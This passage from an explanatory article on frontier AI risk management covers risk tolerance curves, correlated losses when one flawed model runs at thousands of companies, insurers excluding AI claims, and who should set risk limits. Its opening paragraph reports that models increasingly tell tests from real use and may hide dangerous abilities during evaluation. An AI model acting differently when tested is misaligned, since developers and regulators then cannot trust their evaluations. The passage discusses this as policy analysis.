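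New models can also make tests less trustworthy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release. A risk model may then treat an ability as absent when the AI only failed to show it during testing.

### One failure in many copies

Thousands of companies can run copies of the same AI model, so one flaw can hit them all, like the ten offices in the earlier example. If a bad update has a 0.1% annual chance of costing 10,000 companies $1m each, the expected loss is only $10m a year, but there is a 0.1% chance of losing $10bn.

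Insurers call the risk of many losses from one cause accumulation. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the paper that the industry could absorb a $400m or $500m loss at one company that used AI, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

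An exclusion removes the losses from the insurer's curve and leaves them with the companies and the public. It isn't an estimate of the risk, since insurers also avoid risks they can't price. Insurers already simulate a single event, such as a hurricane, hitting many customers, and they could use the same method for a faulty AI update.

### When a curve can show a breach

Any list of scenarios will leave some out, so workshop participants thought that many current models give something close to a lower bound on the risk. A curve from such a model can show that the risk exceeds a tolerance, provided the estimates for the listed scenarios aren't too high. It can't show that the risk is within the tolerance, because the missing scenarios might push the total above it.

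If an estimate based on a few well-understood attacks already exceeds the tolerance, a regulator could require the developer to add safeguards or explain why the estimate is wrong. If it doesn't, the developer would still have to pass capability tests and allow a margin for risks the estimate leaves out. Several risk models built on different assumptions would also help. If the same safeguard reduces the risk most in all of them, that result can be useful even when their totals differ.

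### Who may set the tolerance

Executives' authority to risk their shareholders' money doesn't extend to risking the lives of people who never agreed to the danger. Yet AI developers already decide implicitly how much of that risk to accept each time they release a model. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits, and encourage companies to experiment with their own in the meantime.

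A regulator could set a tolerance curve by starting from the risks people accept in daily life, copying another industry, or weighing costs against benefits. The maritime industry weighed costs against benefits by working out how much benefit aviation provided for each death it risked and applying the same ratio to ships. It measured benefit by companies' revenue. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery, and it would count products that do more harm than good as beneficial.

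Public consultation can make the choice more legitimate, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the public before adopting its safety goals in the 1980s. Those goals covered people living within 50 miles of a plant, but an AI model released in California could help someone attack a city in India, whose residents have no vote on what California tolerates. An international agreement could set a common upper limit and let each country set a stricter one.

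*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that established standards have organisations choose their risk criteria during planning, before they analyse the risk. A regulator that waited for the first estimates before setting a tolerance would face pressure to choose one that the leading companies already met.

The regulator would also need its own analysts. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who wants to carry out attacks and how vulnerable the targets are. Neither could draw a credible curve without the other's information. No public body yet has the power to enforce a common limit on the companies, though Anterola and colleagues suggest that the EU's Code, or a successor to SB 53, could eventually provide one.
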